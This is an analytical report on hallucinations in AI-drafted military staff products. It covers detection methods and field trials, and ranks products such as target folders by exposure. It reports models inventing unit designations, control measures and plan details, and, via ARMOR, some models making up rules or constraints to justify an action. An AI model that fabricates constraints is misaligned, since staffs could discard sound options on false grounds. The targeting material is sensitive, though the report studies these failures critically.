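Four older programs, which mostly compare claims with short search results, were right only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. An adapted research agent, GPT-Researcher, was right 69 per cent of the time, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. Huang and colleagues' agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 87 per cent with GPT-5. Judging by its figures, the GPT-4.1 version caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the sound ones. It cost $1.16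 a claim, or about $93 for an 80-claim draft, which is much less than the cost of four hours of an analyst's time.

Specialists with doctoral-level knowledge judged claims from reports in their own fields. They were right on 61 per cent of the claims with known answers, most of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively better agents, and their accuracy rose to 91 per cent. They changed a correct answer after reading an agent's wrong one in only about 3 per cent of cases. This is good evidence for giving analysts a checker that shows its evidence and letting them make the decision.

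In a system of several agents, an error can enter at any handover. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's text only with the material that agent received. A judge model copies out every passage that supports a sentence, and a program rejects any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the material, so the judge can't invent evidence. A sentence that the remaining passages don't fully support counts as a hallucination. Further steps test whether the agent passed the citations on correctly.

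In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarised several search results at once made mistakes in 62 per cent of the sampled sentences, counting both hallucinations and citation faults. A component of another system, MS-Agent, summarised one document at a time and made mistakes in under 1 per cent. The systems used different models, so the comparison is loose, but a staff could reasonably have an agent summarise reports one at a time before combining them. About 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the agent that assembled them, and nearly a third of that agent's errors were hallucinations. The judge's verdicts matched human ones on 76 per cent of 50 sentences, so individual verdicts should be read with some caution.

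Finding the step where a long run went wrong is harder still. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the logs of agents' work and asked which step caused the false answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the right step in 41 per cent of runs. GPT-5 found it in 40 per cent of runs with five steps or fewer, and in 24 per cent of runs with 11 or more. When the error was in the agent's use of a tool, the five commercial models averaged 12 per cent. These results exclude the easy cases, because Liu and colleagues removed the logs on which four judge models agreed. Newer models may also do much better.

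### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time, and semantic entropy measures this variation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that asks a model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.

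The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose six answers put the 9th Rifle Brigade's headquarters in Torvin, three in Kessen and one in Dorva. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if each named a different town. For a longer text, the program extracts single facts, writes questions that each fact answers, and puts those questions to the model again.

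Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on several models of the time. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its later results are worse. On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reported only 60 per cent for semantic entropy alone, and 82 per cent for a combination of 31 signals that included it.

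The method is useful when no source document exists, but Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Gemini's answers for the location of the monument in Innsbruck were close together but 300 metres off. Similarly, if the prompt contains only the old report on Kessen, all ten answers will probably be "Kessen".

Semantic entropy is also less effective at detecting false claims once a model has started making things up. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, in four small models. The later claims had about 30 per cent lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as numerous. Once a model has invented a prisoner, for example, the prisoner's statement about ammunition follows naturally, so the model shows less uncertainty about it.

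### Reading the model's internal states

A model calculates lists of numbers called hidden states as it processes each token. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether the token is part of a hallucination. In the simplest version, the estimate is σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a probability. This adds almost no computing time, so the software can highlight a doubtful name as the model writes it.

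*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to find invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe rated an invented item as more likely to be fabricated than a real one 87 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for a version of semantic entropy. The training labels came from Claude, which searched the web for each item. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items, so the labels were rather noisy.

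Some internal signals are more useful than others for detecting hallucinations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *What are Models Thinking about?* that a model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token, was more spread out when it hallucinated. The strength of its internal activations barely differed between true and false text.

Probes may not work on unfamiliar material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors trained on one dataset did little better than chance on another. Obeso and colleagues had more success moving probes from one model to another, but they tested them only on public facts. A probe trained on biographies and court cases might be useless on signals reports, and a staff would have to label several hundred of its own examples to find out.

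Users usually can't access the hidden states of commercial models, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the finished text to a second, open model and reads that model's states instead. The method still needs a new threshold when hallucinations are more or less common than in the training data.

### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

The 32 per cent figure for the 80-claim draft is based on independent misses. If all four unsupported claims come from one misread intercept, a checker that also misreads it may miss all four. In the extreme case, the checker catches all four 75 per cent of the time and misses all four the other 25 per cent. With independent misses, it would miss all four only 0.4 per cent of the time.

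A second checker with the same catch rate helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Together the two would catch 94 per cent of unsupported claims and have a 77 per cent chance of catching all four, but they would also raise about 14 false alarms.

This is a reason not to have a model check its own answers. Adams and Banerjee tested HemingwAI with models from several developers, including OpenAI, but by default it writes its answers with Llama 3.2. The only other language model in their list of the software it runs on is Phi 3.5, so by default the model that writes the answer may also do some of the checking. Hobbs and Hinson used three models from three providers, but on a sample of the claims their full checker scored 80.0 per cent, about the same as its strictest model alone, which scored 79.6. Combining models seems to help less than it would if the checkers were independent.

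Using a different model as the checker does not help if both models work from the same faulty material. If the English translation turned a Russian artillery battalion into a division, every checker that reads the English will confirm the division. Any checker that uses a search index missing the report of 9 March will likewise confirm Kessen. When an attack depends on a claim, the checker should work from the original language and use a separate search.

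### Errors that pass every check

A faithful summary of a false source, such as a planted document, passes a citation check because the source supports it. One remedy is to check the source too. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a judge that searches the web for independent evidence of a document's main claim before deciding whether the document is real. That can work for a news story, but the web is unlikely to confirm a secret intercept. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

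A draft can also lead readers to a false conclusion when every claim in it is true. Suppose a draft reads, "The brigade has ordered fuel for 14 March. It has eleven tanks at Dorva. The road east from Dorva is open." Each sentence has a good source, but readers will conclude that an attack is coming. The checker finds no error because the draft never mentions an attack. If the model writes "The brigade is preparing to attack", a strict checker will flag that sentence, but it will also flag every sound judgement in the estimate, since no source states those either. Entailment checks therefore suit an intelligence summary much better than an estimate.

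Some claims cite sources the checker isn't cleared to read. *CompareDR* instructs its judge not to treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and has a separate verdict for insufficient material. A staff needs the same third category, because counting these claims as unsupported would give the analyst too many false alarms, and counting them as supported would let an invented report through. A checker with a higher clearance could read more of the sources, but marking a claim as supported would reveal to readers without that clearance that a report they can't see confirms it. For the most sensitive sources, someone with access has to read the report and decide what the draft can say.

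## Which staff products are most exposed

Tracing claims takes time, so a staff has to choose which documents to check most carefully. Nobody seems to have measured how often language models hallucinate in each kind of staff product. But several units have described what went wrong when they drafted with AI, and errors are easier to catch in some products than in others.

### Where models already draft

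Staffs first used language models to write summaries. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reports that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open sources. The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit also used AI for its reports while in the Pacific. According to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, which quotes a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders. Major Victor Castro told DefenseScoop that the unit also summarised situation reports with a generative model.

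Such units were unusual in 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that less than 2 per cent of the department's 3 million people used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The share is probably much higher now, because the Pentagon has since introduced GenAI.mil, a general AI service for the whole department. A U.S. Marine Corps order of January 2026, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, lets every Marine, civilian employee and contractor with government equipment use it. The order approves the service for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. A Marine can therefore use it to summarise foreign news, but needs another system for a target folder that draws on secret intercepts.

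Thunderforge is meant for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists it as an agentic language-model platform from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, under a March 2025 contract. US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were piloting it for war games, courses of action and theatre-wide plans. There is little public evidence of how good its plans are.

The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a map and helps staffs manage targets, is closer to the decision to strike. It is unclear how much of the text in Maven a language model writes. But planners have used commercial models in ways the supplier had not tested. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic also learned only afterwards that US forces had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026.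 Without validation, a staff has no error rate to plan around, although the model did not necessarily perform badly.

An infantry brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who served on its staff, wrote the most detailed account of drafting with AI in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defence for twenty minutes while a program transcribed him. An AI tool turned the transcript into a draft operations order within the next half hour. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

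The tools gave units the wrong designations and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that staffs use to coordinate movement. They also made up names for control measures, such as boundaries and checkpoints, that were not in the original order, and got some travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors. The captains don't give a count, and nobody can list the errors the chiefs missed.

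*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) classes the movement paragraph of an order as an easy job for language models that mainly involves rephrasing existing information. The brigade's experience suggests that rephrasing can still introduce errors. Its chiefs knew their own battalions and could compare the draft with the division's order. They would have found it much harder to notice a wrong designation for an enemy battalion.

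The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that AI also processed all of the more than 25,000 spot reports that reached the intelligence section in ten days (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). That is about one report every 35 seconds, so people could not have traced them all. Bell gave no error rate, but if the software misread only 1 per cent, the section received more than 250 faulty reports.

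### The Air Force's planning trials

Bell's staff did not let AI develop courses of action, because he thinks language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The US Air Force has had better results with AI-written plans. In its DASH trials in Las Vegas, software companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A later trial, MASH, combined the kinds of tools built in the first three trials.

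| Trial | Task | People alone | With the software or by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | Recommend what to do about a target or problem | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan the whole action, with supporting forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
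| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks together | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time |

After DASH-1, the Air Force said the machines' errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Officials gave a less consistent account of DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said not all of the machine's plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle, and so harder for a reviewer to catch. Claude gave The War Zone the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

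Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, again said the software's error rate was on par with people's. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, he added that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Both officers may be right, because people also make plans that don't work. But software makes many more faulty plans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 of 6,000 would be faulty, although the tools ranked their suggestions and an operator would presumably look only at the top few.

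The Air Force says AI tools outperformed human planners in its DASH-3 experiment. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools, and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) names only "the Air Force" as the judge of the plans. It is unclear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they assessed.

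The design favoured the machines in several ways, as Ohlund acknowledged. The participants had mostly trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand and then solve unfamiliar problems under time pressure without their usual systems. The company behind the best tool had first cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narratives so that its software could read them. The published 97 per cent is the score of the best of the seven tools, not their average. The result is good evidence that software can beat an overloaded crew on a well-prepared problem, but weaker evidence that it can beat an experienced joint staff. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

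The result is also weak evidence on whether the companies had fixed the fault with the infrared weapon. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. A plan could therefore count as viable in DASH-3 and still fail in cloudy weather.

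Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3. This is hard to interpret without knowing which tools were language models. The Air Force has not named the companies, and it welcomed "many different AI/automation approaches" in its invitation to the 2026 event, reproduced in FedOps' *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026). Ohlund mentioned language models as a particular risk, so some teams probably used them. But producing 300 solutions per problem in an hour seems more typical of a program that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons. Such a program can't invent a weapon because it chooses only from a list, though it can still choose a bad one.

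At least two more rounds have followed. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that in one, MASH, operators tested the tools with the developers sitting directly behind them. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the July 2026 round, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. Both accounts praise the tools' speed, but neither gives a percentage of viable plans to compare with the 97 per cent.

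### Tests at staff colleges

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students carried out mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, its limits and the enemy's likely layout. Two other students built AI agents to do the same job, using models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is now old. The agents wrote running estimates, a description of the enemy's probable positions and a list of high-value targets. The team of fourteen took about five hours, and the pair took two.

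The AI team's briefing scored 60 per cent for "equivalence" to the human one, and 90 per cent without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. These scores measure resemblance rather than accuracy, and a slide with an invented enemy battalion could look very much like a slide with a real one. The article gives no count of invented units or facts. The design also made inventions harder to catch, because the last agent assembled the slides from the other agents' text without access to the original documents, so it could not check a unit's name.

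In a war game at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, for an initial plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on resources. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

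Researchers have found similar faults outside the colleges. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of models' military decisions, includes a fluent plan that turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 two-man sniper teams. The plan also relied on making the enemy expect a helicopter attack during a dust storm that would have made one impossible. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found that some models made up rules or constraints when they had to justify an action, which could lead a staff to discard its best option.

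None of these accounts gives a rate of invented units, facts or references that a headquarters could apply to its own drafts, so any ranking of the products has to be based on their characteristics.

### Six products on five criteria

Each specific name or number is a chance for error. If a model gets 1 per cent of details wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error is 18 per cent in a document with 20 details and 63 per cent in one with 100. AI can also make documents longer. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an exercise in which a language model stood in for the headquarters above the students' own, and reports that the written products averaged 20 pages with the model's help.

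Models are much less accurate about little-known people and places than about famous ones, so staff products that contain obscure details are more exposed. Checking those details against an independent database, such as a gazetteer or a stock record, can reveal errors without any judgement about the enemy. Readers who can see the sources may catch errors the database misses, but they may not have time to check if action follows quickly.

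The table scores each product from one to three on each criterion, with three for the most exposed. The scores are judgements based on the evidence, and another analyst could easily change several of them, so a one-point difference between totals means very little.

| Product | Many names and numbers | Obscure details | No independent database | Sources out of sight | Action follows soon | Total |
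|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target folder | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Order of battle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Intelligence summary | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Enemy situation assessment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Course of action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Logistics estimate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The target folder is tied for most exposed because its details are precise and obscure, and staff have the least time to correct them. A gazetteer can confirm that a town exists and an image can confirm that a building stands at given coordinates, but no database reliably shows whether the building is a headquarters this week. A recall notice is useless after the strike. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces run through their prepared targets and demand new ones. A staff under that pressure has a strong reason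 to let a model fill in the folder and less time to check what it wrote.

The Brazilian Air Force study *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) shows the appeal of automating target reports and how little of that work has been tested. Four image analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions from a manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. They took an average of 26.5 minutes and scored eight out of ten. A retrieval system that runs without an internet connection got the same score in 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand at six out of seven, so they would probably welcome help. But the system didn't write a report, and its score on questions from a manual doesn't show that it could identify a radar in a photograph.

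The order of battle scores as high for nearly the opposite reason. An entry in it doesn't directly trigger a strike, so an error may do no harm for weeks. But the list is almost entirely made up of the details that models handle worst, such as the names of an enemy's commanders and the locations of its battalions. Other staff sections also use it to check their own work. If a model adds a deputy commander who doesn't exist, an analyst who later checks the same name in a draft summary against the order of battle will find it there. An entry may combine years of reports, which makes it especially hard to trace a name to its source.

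Logistics estimates are the least exposed, even though they are full of numbers. Most of the numbers describe the staff's own fuel, ammunition and vehicles, which supply records can confirm, and ordinary software can repeat the arithmetic. Johansson and Riihonen doubt that language models add much to existing inventory systems, and think they are mainly useful for text work such as answering questions and producing documents. If a staff uses them that way, the model never has to supply a quantity from memory. Breaking Defense reported that supply officers who tried a ChatGPT-like tool in GIDE 9, an earlier US exercise, thought it had great potential for sorting through details and outlining options. For this ranking, an estimate of the enemy's fuel belongs with the enemy situation assessment, because the staff's own supply records can't confirm it.

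Despite the trials in Las Vegas, courses of action score low because a plan deals mostly with the staff's own forces. Anyone with a list of trained snipers could see that 125 teams was too many, and the players at the War College noticed the missing resources within half an hour. A war game gives the staff another chance to find such faults. But a plan also inherits any errors in the intelligence products. A feasible plan to block an attack on 14 March still wastes a brigade if no attack is coming. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) calls for the highest precision in mission analysis, because an error there makes a flawed plan much more likely.

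The target folder still ranks first, alone or tied, if any one of the five criteria except speed is left out. Without speed, the order of battle ranks first. Logistics still ranks last unless the visibility of sources is left out, in which case courses of action rank below it.

### The case against the ranking

The best reason to distrust this result is that the criteria suit fabrications better than false inferences. Counting names and numbers shows where a model might invent something, but not where it might misread a real source. The false report about the Chinese ship probably contained a false inference, and one sentence about the cargo was enough to put aircraft in the air. An enemy situation assessment consists largely of sentences like that one, but it scores only one point for names and numbers.

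A sixth criterion, how much of the product is inference, would partly correct this. Assessments and courses of action might get three points, target folders and logistics estimates two, and summaries and orders of battle one. Target folders would get two because deciding what a building is for is itself an inference. The target folder would still lead, with 15 points, and the assessment would rise to 14, level with the order of battle.

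The ranking also compares single documents, while a staff's total errors depend on how many documents it produces. A forward brigade that issues a summary every 12 hours publishes about 60 a month. If each has 40 claims and 1 per cent are false, the brigade publishes 24 false claims a month. If a headquarters lets AI write its summaries but not its target folders, most of its hallucinations will be in the summaries.

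How exposed a staff product is may depend as much on its drafter as on the type of product. The Marine Corps' staff college gave a few students a language model for four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students were more likely to use it outside their own field, partly because they knew that models hallucinate and expected better answers to basic questions than to expert ones. One artillery officer was much keener to use the model when acting as a supply or information planner. This is reasonable if he asks only basic questions, but he is less likely to notice a wrong answer about supply than one about artillery. A logistics estimate he drafts with AI could easily be less reliable than a target folder from an analyst who has studied the target area for years.
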